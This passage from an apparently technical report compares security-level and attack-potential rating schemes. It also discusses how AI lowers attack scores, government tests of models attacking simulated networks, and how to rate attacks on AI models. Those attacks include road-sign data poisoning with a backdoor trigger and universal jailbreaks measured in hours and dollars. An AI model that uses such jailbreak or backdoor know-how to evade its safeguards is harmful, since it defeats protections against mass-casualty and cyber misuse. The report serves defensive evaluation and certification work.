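where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A threat with likelihood 3 and impact 3 has a risk of 9 and needs SL 2. One with likelihood 4 and impact 2 has a risk of 8 and needs only SL 1.

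Braband objected that the draft did not justify the figure of 4 and that it produced a single number, although the owner needs seven, one for each foundational requirement. Braband also objected that the draft used a level to mean an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the series used it to describe an attacker, and that nothing connected the two meanings. The draft failed its vote and the committee started again. Braband concluded that quantifying risk reduction in security as engineers do in safety seems to be a fallacy. ISAGCA's example matrix still assumes that each SL reduces risk about tenfold, which is the ratio between neighbouring SILs.

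Braband preferred a method from a German railway guideline, DKE 0831-104, which starts from the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker. Engineers may then lower the level by one step if the attacker would have to come to the site, could be traced, or could do only limited damage to safety. The traceability condition seems to bring likelihood back in, because it matters mainly by deterring people who fear being caught and does not make an attack harder to carry out.

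The wider disagreement is over whether engineers can analyse safety and security separately. Braband wants to separate the requirements and approvals as far as possible, and the subtitle of Braband's *Safety vs. Security* (2023) also calls separation of concerns a good strategy. *Railway applications*, a European specification for railway cybersecurity based on IEC 62443, takes a similar approach. It leaves out functional safety requirements but aims to stop attacks from reducing a system's safety or reliability. In a 2019 message to colleagues who maintain IEC 61508, Ladkin accepted separation only up to a point, because safety and security are both properties of the whole system.

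### A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour

A safety engineer might have a target of at most one dangerous failure per billion hours, or about one every 114,000 years. One successful attack on the system every thousand years would add 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, more than a hundred times the target. No security level is evidence that successful attacks will be rarer than one every thousand years. The engineer therefore can't convert the level into a rate and add it to the failure rates of the system's sensor and valve, or assume that SL 4 is good enough for SIL 4.

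But the engineer can use the level to say that the calculated rate holds as long as nobody with more than a certain capability interferes. Ladkin gives the example of a device that cuts off a building's electricity when current leaks. In the safety analysis, the engineer may assume from experience that the device malfunctions once a year, but an intruder who reprograms it after each repair could make it malfunction every day.

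The SIL's failure rate also leaves out design faults. Ladkin (2019) explains in *IEC TR 63069* that for these, engineers need only show a "systematic capability", which the standard links to tables of methods. An IEC SL is much closer to this part of a SIL, because in both cases experts have listed measures they consider adequate without a measured failure rate to confirm it.

Blanquart and colleagues sensibly suggest that a system's safety level can determine how rigorously engineers develop and check its protection, because the owner of a more critical system should be more certain that the protection works as intended. The strength the protection needs depends on who might attack, which requires a separate threat analysis. A highly critical function that few people can reach may need only modest protection, but its engineers should check that protection very thoroughly. The automotive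 industry's separation of CAL and TAF follows much the same logic.

### Adding ordered categories

Layman, proficient and expert are ordered categories. An expert has more skill than a proficient person, but the order does not show how much more. Braband made this point about the 2015 draft, which multiplied numbers that only ranked its categories. The draft could have used letters instead, and then B times C would have had no meaning.

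The Common Criteria table is less crude, because its points are more than ranks. Window of opportunity, for example, scores 0, 1, 4 and 10, which reflects a judgement that the later steps are larger. Adding the points makes sense if a point stands for the same increase in difficulty in every factor. The table adds 3 points each for needing an expert instead of a proficient person, restricted documents instead of public ones, and a month instead of a week. For the sum to be right, each of these changes must make any attack harder by the same amount, whatever else the attack requires. The Common Criteria handbook provides no evidence for this, and it warns that one factor can partly replace another, which suggests that the difficulty each change adds varies from attack to attack.

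These two invented attacks have the same total:

| Factor | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | five months (15) | one day (0) |
| Expertise | proficient (3) | multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the product | public (0) | sensitive (7) |
| Window of opportunity | easy (1) | unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | standard (0) | specialised (4) |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

A patient hobbyist could carry out attack A, while attack B needs several experts and the maker's internal documents. The product's owner would expect very different people to attempt them, but both are rated Moderate, so a product open to either one can pass AVA_VAN.3 and no higher. If attack B takes three days instead of one, its total rises to 20, in the High band, and a product whose easiest attack is B then passes AVA_VAN.4.

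Whether the two attacks tie depends on the table. With ENISA's smartcard points for identification, attack A scores 9 and attack B scores 15. Both tables put the categories in the same order, so the order alone is not enough to tell whether the attacks are equally hard.

Sometimes no amount of one factor can make up for a lack of another. Suppose an attack is trivial except that it requires a design secret that only five employees know and no testing can reveal. The secret adds 11 points, so the attack is in the Enhanced-Basic band and the product fails AVA_VAN.3. Yet attackers with no contact among the five employees would fail, however much skill and equipment they had. The handbook addresses one such case by ruling out an attack altogether if the window of opportunity is insufficient. It also notes that less skilled attackers generally get less out of their equipment, which means the value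 of one factor can depend on another.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by describing the expected attackers factor by factor, for example as experts with specialised equipment, which the handbook allows. The German railway guideline avoids addition by using a lookup table to set the provisional level:

| Attacker's know-how | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
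| Common | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An attacker with extended resources and common know-how gets a 4, but one with extended know-how and low resources gets only a 3, because money can buy skill. Adding the scores would treat the two attackers alike. Lowering the result by one step afterwards is also legitimate, because it uses only the order of the levels. ENISA's sectoral method also avoids addition. It takes the higher of two numbers, which requires assuming that risk class 3 and attack potential 3 call for equally strong protection.

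### Do laboratories agree?

A points table can be useful without measuring anything exactly. If all laboratories apply the same table in the same way and reach similar results, buyers can compare their certificates even though the exchange rates between factors are a convention. This argument is most plausible for smartcards, where ENISA's guidance draws on evaluation experience and industry advice. Even where it holds, an attack with 28 points is not necessarily twice as hard as one with 14.

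Laboratories can differ in which attacks they find as well as in how they score them. Under the handbook, evaluators may come across possible vulnerabilities during other work. What they notice depends on their experience and knowledge, and the handbook acknowledges that this approach is not reproducible, although evaluators must document what they find. Because the easiest successful attack decides the result, one laboratory can fail a product that another passes if it finds an attack the other missed, even if both would have scored that attack the same.

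The direct test of agreement on scores would be for several laboratories to rate the same attacks independently. Published results of this kind are hard to find, and the existing evidence is indirect. Malacario and colleagues examined whether the exploitability part of a CVSS score could predict a flaw's attack potential. They selected 20 vulnerabilities from their agency's own laboratory, all discovered by the same evaluator, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. This was a precaution, and they did not measure any disagreement. They also called for a user guide to make judgements more consistent. If researchers hesitate to pool different evaluators' ratings within a single laboratory, it would be rash to assume that laboratories in different countries agree.

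Their predictions matched the evaluator's attack potential level in 12 of the 20 cases. In their preferred version, four predictions were too low and four too high, so CVSS is a poor substitute for an evaluator's rating. In reports from the car industry, groups of analysts interpreted window of opportunity differently, which also suggests that people can disagree about how to rate the factors. Smartcard certificates may be consistent as much because the certification body rules on disputed scores as because laboratories agree independently.

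## What happens to the ratings when attackers use AI

The door unit from the earlier example passes AVA_VAN.3 because an expert needs up to two weeks to extract its key, using documents that the maker shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. An attacker with a capable AI model may need less time, less skill and fewer documents. The score would then fall even though the unit has not changed.

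### Which points AI can remove

AI affects elapsed time most directly. A model can read code, test ideas and write programs faster than a person, and an attacker can run many copies of it overnight. AI can also lower the expertise score, because a less skilled attacker can ask the model to explain a step or carry it out.

How AI affects the rating for knowledge of the product depends on where the attacker gets that knowledge. If an attacker can work out the design by examining the product (reverse engineering), confidential documents only save time. O'Donoghue considers counting reverse engineering under time when rating software attacks, and so treating the attacker as needing no inside knowledge, but notes that the Common Criteria do not work quite like that. A model that is good at reverse engineering makes this route easier, but it cannot recover a secret that is not in the product, such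 as a password that five employees have memorised.

AI helps attackers much less with physical access and laboratory equipment. It doesn't get them past a guard or lower the price of an oscilloscope. But the Common Criteria handbook counts extensive attack programs as specialised equipment and very sophisticated software as bespoke equipment, and a model may be able to write both. AI can also make an attack fast enough to fit into a window of opportunity that used to be too short. Evaluators rule out a two-week attack on a key that changes every week, but they would have to score it if AI cut the work to four days.

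Time, expertise and knowledge account for up to 38 of the table's 57 points. A remote attack on software may score points only on these three factors, so AI could in principle reduce its score to zero. An attack that needs difficult access (10) and bespoke laboratory equipment (7) keeps at least 17 points, even if AI removes the points for the other three factors. A product whose easiest attack scores 17 still passes AVA_VAN.3.

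Now suppose a proficient person can use AI to extract the door unit's key within a day and to infer from the unit itself what the restricted documents would have revealed.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to two weeks (2) | up to a day (0) |
| Expertise | expert (6) | proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the product | restricted (3) | public (0) |
| Window of opportunity | easy (1) | easy (1) |
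| Equipment | specialised (4) | specialised (4) |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

A total of 8 is in the Basic band, so the unit now fails every AVA_VAN level. These illustrative numbers show how AI assistance changes a rating calculated from the table. They do not measure what any model can do to a real lock.

The unit fails the lowest levels only if all three scores fall. If only the time score falls, the total is 14 and the unit still passes AVA_VAN.3. If it loses only the 3 points for expertise or only the 3 for knowledge, the total is 13 and it fails AVA_VAN.3. Losing both gives 10, which is still enough for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2. On the automotive scale, a fall in all three scores would raise the attack's feasibility from medium to high. If the impact is severe, the risk value would rise from 4 to 5.

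The smartcard method already assumes that the second attacker has step-by-step instructions, so AI changes the exploitation score less than the identification score. In the earlier example, a card with a good script scored 13 for identification and 9 for exploitation. If a proficient person with AI (2) could find the attack in a week (2) from public information (0) with the same specialised equipment (3), identification would score 7. The total would fall from 22 to 16, which would drop the card from AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.2.

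### Tests of models working alone

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, provides some of the most detailed evidence on skill. It reports that models in 2025 completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The first model to complete an expert-level task also appeared that year.

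The AI Security Institute also measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length of time doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, the institute had estimated eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the trend, with success rates near 100% on the longest tasks. The institute had limited how much text a model could process on each task. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a length.

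These results provide more evidence about expertise than about time as scored in the handbook. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which adds at most 1 point for time. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks that would take an expert months.

Cyber ranges, simulated networks that testers can safely attack, require longer sequences of work. In spring 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defences, and the model started with access to it.

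The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. These results came within a year of the institute's tests on undefended networks.

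The conditions still favoured the models. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal using the public version would face the safeguards, and a real company might notice the intrusion. A corporate network also differs as a target from a sealed device like the door unit.

### Help for less skilled people

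The expertise factor depends on how much better a person does with a model than without one. Tests of models working alone do not measure this, and there is less evidence of other kinds.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change an attacker's chance of success. In their scenario, a criminal group had already got into a large company's network and had to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers showed the experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from a public benchmark and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its model could solve. The experts wrote down their estimates, discussed them and revised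 them.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Current models are probably closer to the second case, since the hardest of the five tasks took the fastest human team five and a half hours. These estimates are opinions from a two-hour workshop. Only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The estimates assume that the group has got past the model's safeguards, but even then the experts thought the group could fail with a very capable model.

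*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to each step of an attack and to named types of attacker. Its instructions for estimators state that people have to spend time correcting a model's errors and that uncaught errors make failure more likely. This keeps the attacker's own ability separate from the model's, whereas the points table combines them in one total.

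CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, describes a case from outside the laboratory in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill, was briefly the most prolific ransomware group in the world, and analysts at Check Point Research found that AI had generated much of its attack software. The case shows that people with limited skills can already use AI in large-scale attacks. One group's output doesn't show how far AI lowers a score, however, and ransomware victims are often much easier targets than certified products.

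### More known flaws, no matching rise in attacks

AI is also helping people find flaws in software already in use. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes from a speech by Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Horne, major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. He credits AI with speeding up both discovery and repair.

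Experts have not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discoveries. But Horne sees a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, and some of this year's flaws may prove useful to attackers later.

AI has made it possible to find many more flaws, but attacks have not visibly increased to match, which illustrates the difference between feasibility and likelihood. When an attack becomes easier, its score should still fall, but an owner should not assume that risk has risen by the same amount.

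### When skill no longer comes with money and motive

A product's IEC capability level is based on a list of functions, not on points that would need recalculating when attackers use AI. A controller certified at level 2 therefore stays at level 2 however good attackers become, but level 2 may no longer be the right target for the plant.

Assuming that an attacker's skills, resources and motivation rise together was a reasonable simplification when learning to attack industrial control systems took years, because few people would make that effort without funding or a strong motive. If a model supplies the skill, a person with a small budget and a passing grudge could have the means and skills of level 3 but the resources and motivation of level 2. A cheap attack also requires less motivation. AI agents can also replace some resources by doing work that an attacker would otherwise pay people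 to do.

CERT-EU notes that state-linked groups have long searched for vulnerabilities on a scale most defenders cannot match, and argues that AI lets others work at that pace. In *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) likewise expect attackers' costs to fall and their numbers to grow.

The definitions do not specify which attribute an owner should go by when the attributes point to different levels. Going by skill would raise the target from level 2 to level 3, and the number of component requirements from 93 to 116. Going by money and motive would keep the target at level 2, but the owner would be relying on a guess about who wants to attack the plant. Where an attack could kill people, going by skill is safer. The case for moving from level 3 to level 4 is weaker, because both levels assume an attacker with industrial skills.

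How urgent this is depends on how well models can attack industrial equipment, but Zero Energy simulates a corporate network instead. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This is a forecast, although the centre is well placed to make one.

### Evaluators and defenders have the same tools

AI also helps the people who test and repair products. If a laboratory's evaluators use the same models as attackers, they will find more weaknesses before certification, and the developer can fix them. A pass would then be better evidence of security than it is today. CERT-EU has tried something similar with a set of AI agents that test applications, write a patch for each confirmed flaw and prepare the change for review. The agents used publicly available models and found exploitable flaws in production-grade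 software.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI agents exploit and repair software flaws. They gave agents flaws in five software environments for which no solution was public, and scored both the exploits and the repairs from 0 to 1. Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three. On 209 publicly known flaws, agents using GPT-5.5 were much better at attacking than agents using the older GPT-5.3-Codex (201 exploited, compared with 161) but hardly better at repairing (178 repaired, compared with 175). The tests for a successful attack and a successful repair differ, so the gap between the two results is only a rough guide to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

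The repairs were also less reliable than they first appeared. In 92 of 524 test intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded. In certification, too, a developer may block the attack that a laboratory reported but leave a similar one open.

Defenders also have more work to do than attackers after finding a flaw. CERT-EU points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to check every finding and test every patch before installing it. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install patches. Operators of critical infrastructure often have to keep old equipment running continuously, with few opportunities for testing.

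Physical access and judgement still limit attackers. To extract the door unit's key, an attacker has to obtain a unit and connect measuring equipment to it. Attackers also have to choose a target, avoid detection and recognise when the AI model is wrong. The points table covers only part of this judgement, under expertise, and most published tests leave out the need to avoid detection. The counter-case is therefore strongest for software that its maker can update quickly. It is of little help to someone whose door unit is already installed, because better testing of later units won't repair it.

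### What the standards already say about ageing

The Common Criteria handbook anticipates that new technology can make old attacks easier. The relevant clause applies to composed products, which combine components that laboratories have already evaluated separately. Evaluators must search for weaknesses that have become public since the components were evaluated. They can normally skip weaknesses that were already public at that time, but they must look at one again if it is apparent that the attack potential it requires has fallen significantly, for example because of new technology.

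This describes the effect of AI well, but the clause applies only when someone builds a certified component into a new product and has the result evaluated. It does not cover a product that stays in use on its own, and it relies on evaluators noticing the change.

Under the EU's certification scheme, EUCC, a certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and its holder has to monitor new information about vulnerabilities. If the threat environment changes while the product stays the same, a laboratory can reassess the product, concentrating on the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) and reusing earlier results that still apply. It is hard to decide when better AI counts as a changed threat environment. After certification, the holder learns more about the product than anyone else, but it has little reason to request a reassessment that could lose it the certificate.

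As of May 2026, GlobalPlatform's work on software attack ratings lists AI agents only under the time factor. If the group treats AI only as a way to save time, it will miss much of the effect. The door unit loses 2 points for time but 6 for expertise and knowledge.

### Three possible repairs

Certification bodies could respond in three ways, which give different results for the door unit:

| Repair | Score | Result |
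| --- | --- | --- |
| rescore the factors, assuming the attacker has AI | 8 | fails every level |
| count AI as bespoke equipment | 11 | passes AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| shorten the certificate's validity | 16 until it expires | passes AVA_VAN.3 until then |

Rescoring requires the least change. The handbook already allows expertise or software to substitute for time, and an evaluator who extracts a key in a day with a model's help has direct evidence for the lower score. But the score then depends on which model the laboratory used and how well its staff used it, so two laboratories could disagree unless the certification body specifies a reference model. Rescoring could also push many remote attacks into the lowest band, where the scale does not distinguish between them.

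The definitions give some support for counting AI as equipment, since bespoke equipment includes tools that suppliers release only to selected users. Anthropic, for example, initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work. Rating a model as bespoke would raise the door unit's equipment score from 4 to 7. But the price suggests a standard rating, since a $50 run is far below the €10,000 limit for standard equipment in the smartcard method.

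Any extra points would also be short-lived. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models, which is consistent with a lag of several months. Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models by training them further. A model that counts as bespoke when the evaluation starts could be standard equipment soon after the certificate is issued.

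Shortening the validity of certificates limits how long buyers rely on an old result, without changing how attacks are scored. But if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so even a one-year certificate could be badly out of date before it expires. Frequent full evaluations would be expensive, because testing a new chip for AVA_VAN.5 takes about three person-months. Letting a certificate expire also doesn't protect the cards and locks already in use.

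The most practical combination is to have evaluators use current models when they score new products, and to reassess existing certificates after a major advance in AI, even if the holder hasn't asked. Counting AI as equipment as well adds little. Laboratories should also record which models they used and when. Otherwise, someone reading the certificate three years later cannot tell whether "two weeks of expert work" meant work with or without AI.

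## Rating attacks on AI models

An AI model can be an attacker's target as well as a tool. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it, such as a stop sign that a car's camera system takes for a speed limit sign. Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets a language model to comply with a request its maker trained it to refuse. These attacks can work on software that has no programming errors, and the attacker doesn't need to steal the model. The existing points tables give a laboratory little help in scoring these attacks.

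### A points table for deep learning

ISO and IEC are developing an attack potential table for deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples. BSI, the British standards body, opened the proposed standard for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

The drafters' main concern is the volume of research, because evaluators have to search public sources for attacks that might work on the product. From 2022 to 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 had "poisoning attacks" and 568 "deep learning privacy". Reading the first group alone, at twenty minutes a paper, would take one evaluator about 115 working days, while a low-assurance evaluation should take a few months in total.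 Ordinary software poses a milder version of the problem, and GlobalPlatform (2026) wants a method for getting through long lists of public vulnerabilities in limited time.

Evaluators would use attack potential to set aside papers describing attacks that need a stronger attacker than the product must resist. They can already do this in principle with the generic table in the Common Criteria handbook, but the drafters see two faults in it. It contains nothing specific to deep learning, so evaluators can't apply it without changes or extra guidance. Its four grades of attacker also don't match the three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high) in the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

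The drafters therefore want to restate the five factors in terms that researchers already use. They don't assign the terms to particular factors, but the closest matches are fairly clear:

| Proposed term | What it describes | Closest existing factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| black-box or white-box | whether the attacker sees only the model's answers or also knows its inner workings | knowledge of the product |
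| GPU time | computing time on graphics chips | elapsed time and equipment |
| number of queries | how many inputs the attacker must try on the model | window of opportunity |
| imperceptibility | whether a person would notice the change | window of opportunity, as risk of being noticed |

Three cases illustrate how the filter would work:

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to examine | Attacks to leave out |
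| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | image recognition for personal use, with no security role | black-box attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product | those in which the attacker has to train a model |
| significant | an automated cashier that recognises drinks and other items | physical ones that researchers have shown to work with real objects | most of those that only alter a digital image |
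| high | recognition of objects for autonomous driving | white-box attacks with full knowledge of the training data, the model and its defences | none named |

In the cashier case, a shopper might stick a printed pattern on an expensive item so that the system charges for a cheaper one. For the car, the laboratory would also have to make promising digital attacks work on a real road, with changing light and camera angles, which is closer to research than to routine testing.

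The filter depends on the attacker's access as well as effort. A shopper can put a sticker on a bottle but normally can't edit the image on its way from the camera to the computer. The filter therefore excludes digital attacks, even those that take little effort.

Treating white-box knowledge as a sign of a strong attacker is riskier, because it works only while the model's inner workings are secret. If the maker of a personal photo app builds it on a model that anyone can download, any attacker can easily get most of that knowledge. A laboratory that left out white-box attacks would then miss some of the easiest ones.

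"High" could also have two meanings. A product can get a "high" certificate under the EU's certification scheme at AVA_VAN.3. Suppose an attack on a car's recognition system needs an expert (6 points) and details that the maker shares with only a few individuals (11 points). The total of 17 points means the attack needs Moderate potential, so a product vulnerable to it could still pass AVA_VAN.3. Yet the drafters want laboratories to concentrate on this kind of attack when the risk is high. The standard is supposed to include guidance on matching its levels to existing regulations, and that guidance will have to resolve the conflict.

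### Progress and the companion standard

ISO/IEC began work on the table in September 2025. ISO lists it at stage 20.60, the end of a comment period on a working draft. The committee draft and the international ballots come later. In March 2026 the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, asked experts for further attack scenarios. Its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) also called for an updated draft by 12 June and comments on it by the end of July.

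The official scope is image recognition, although people may use the table in other fields. The project's leaders are also interested in language models and in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of a project editor's conference talk scheduled for October, covers threats to both. It also mentions a possible later project to try out the scores on a model product. Such a trial could show whether laboratories agree on the scores.

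A companion project, ISO/IEC 26160, covers the rest of the evaluation. According to ISO, it will add notes on AI to the Common Criteria's assurance requirements and to the tasks evaluators perform. The working group will also consider a new class of security functions for AI products. It planned a first working draft for June 2026.

Both projects came out of a preliminary study that began in April 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026). Another study examines whether AI fits the Common Criteria's concept of a target of evaluation, which assumes a product on the owner's premises. An online model that its maker can change overnight fits this concept poorly, because a certificate describes the version the laboratory tested.

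### Steps, seconds and megabytes

A points table produces a single total, but Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to directly measure the effort needed to attack a model and concluded that no single value could represent it.

Researchers tested a data poisoning attack on a neural network that recognises German road signs, as an autonomous vehicle would have to. The attack affected half of the training images and caused the network to misclassify images containing a hidden pattern, known as a backdoor. The network had no defences because the researchers wanted to find the greatest damage for the least effort. They used a published software toolkit and an ordinary desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6%.

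| Indicator | How they measured it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| attack steps | sub-goals the attacker must reach: 10 for knowledge, 6 for the goal, 5 for aiming at a specific or random label | 21 |
| attack time | time to train the network and carry out the attack | 1,037 seconds |
| computing resources | hardware in use | 9% of the processor and 8.1 GB of graphics memory |
| extent of damage | loss of performance on four standard measures | 4.62 |

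The damage score appears to contain an error. The method subtracts each of the four results after the attack from 1 and adds the differences. The published results (0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01) give 3.89, and the sum can't exceed 4. This doesn't affect the conclusion that the measures of effort (steps, seconds and megabytes) have no common unit and an analyst has to interpret them separately.

The conclusion is a weaker objection to ISO/IEC 25959 than it seems, because a points table needs only agreed exchange rates, and a committee can choose one between queries and GPU hours. The study suggests that the committee will have to set these rates by judgement because it can't derive them from measurements. The study also covers only one attack on one undefended network, and Schröder and Breier had no comparable data for others.

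Their own indicators have a similar problem. Adding up the steps treats choosing a backdoor as the same amount of work as training a second model. The time of 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, depends mostly on the computer and doesn't include the time someone needs to learn how to carry out the attack.

A more serious gap is that no indicator covers how the attacker gets access to the training images. This could be the hardest part of the attack, and the generic table can at least account for it. Suppose a proficient person (3 points) can carry out the attack within a day (0) on a standard computer (0). If the maker trains its model on pictures that anyone can upload, the attacker needs only public knowledge (0) and access is easy (1), for a total of 4. If the pictures are on an internal server, the attacker might need sensitive knowledge (7) and access might be difficult (10), for a total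 of 20. These scores are illustrative, but they put the same 17 minutes of computing in the lowest band in the first case and the High band in the second.

### Hours and dollars to break a safeguard

Evaluators of language models have started to report the effort an attack takes without using a points table. At the UK's AI Security Institute, experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a range of malicious requests. To count, the jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

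In one comparison, the experts tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. They succeeded with the first in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and a new method, about 40 times as much effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

Results also vary widely with what the attacker wants and which model they attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute (Davies, 2025), gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In the institute's comparison, models' scores on a general science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks.

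In a 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It took six hours to develop, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The research organisation FAR.AI states resistance in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled jailbreaks from a stock of 67 known building blocks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. These are their results from July 2026:

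| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

A thousand failures show only that this kind of search would rarely find a universal jailbreak, not that none exists. The researchers therefore calculated a minimum cost for the last two models, and the true cost could be much higher.

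The two organisations' methods resemble the two approaches in the Common Criteria. The institute's experts can try any attack that might work, as in the attack-based approach. FAR.AI uses a published set of attack types, as in the specification-based approach, and leaves out methods that adapt to the model's responses. This makes models easier to compare but misses some attacks. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the model the institute had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates and the narrower range of attacks may each explain part of the difference.

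FAR.AI also sets a pass mark, which the institute's hour counts lack. Its minimal standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers stress that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure.

### What an hour count leaves out

Stating how many hours an attack takes and how skilled the attacker must be is close to giving an attack potential rating. These are two of the rating's five factors, and the other three vary little for a public chatbot because anyone can open an account, the attacker needs no inside knowledge, and an ordinary computer is enough.

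The institute's two models score the same on the generic table, however, because ten minutes and seven hours both count as "up to 1 day", which adds no points. Even if both attacks needed an expert, each would score 6, and a product with such a weakness fails every AVA_VAN level. A safeguard would have to resist an expert for more than two weeks to reach 10 points and pass AVA_VAN.1. Even the stronger safeguard is therefore weak by the standards of certified products. But a scale on which a 40-fold improvement makes no difference does little to help someone choose between chatbots, so a table for language models would need finer time steps within the first day.

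A dollar figure can combine labour and computing, which partly solves Schröder and Breier's problem of units. The figure still depends on the method of attack. When experts chose the combinations, the share that worked on Grok 4.5 rose from about 6% to 77%, so a more skilled attacker needs fewer attempts. The $58 figure also applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it doesn't cover access that is not for sale, such as a way into a company's training data.

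Both measures mainly describe identification rather than exploitation. Once an expert has spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, a layman with an ordinary computer may be able to copy the prompt in a minute, and this exploitation step adds only 2 points on the smartcard scale. It then doesn't matter how long a novice would have needed to find the jailbreak alone.

How long the prompt remains useful depends on how the maker responds. A company that runs its model online can block a jailbreak for all users at once. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies block those that circulate widely, so the researchers adapted the underlying ideas, which often still worked. An attacker who follows a published method may also have to adapt it, so exploitation can take some effort even after the method is public.

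Evaluators could measure this by giving a finished jailbreak to less skilled people and timing them, first on the original model and again after the company has updated its safeguards. The second test would be pointless for open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that other people run.

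## Security levels for protecting AI model weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards and ignore every later update. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels to protect against such theft. Thieves might be interested because, by the report's figures, training a leading model had by then cost as much as $200 million, while running a stolen one would cost less than a cent per thousand words.

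### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation:

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateur attempts | one person with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | nothing |
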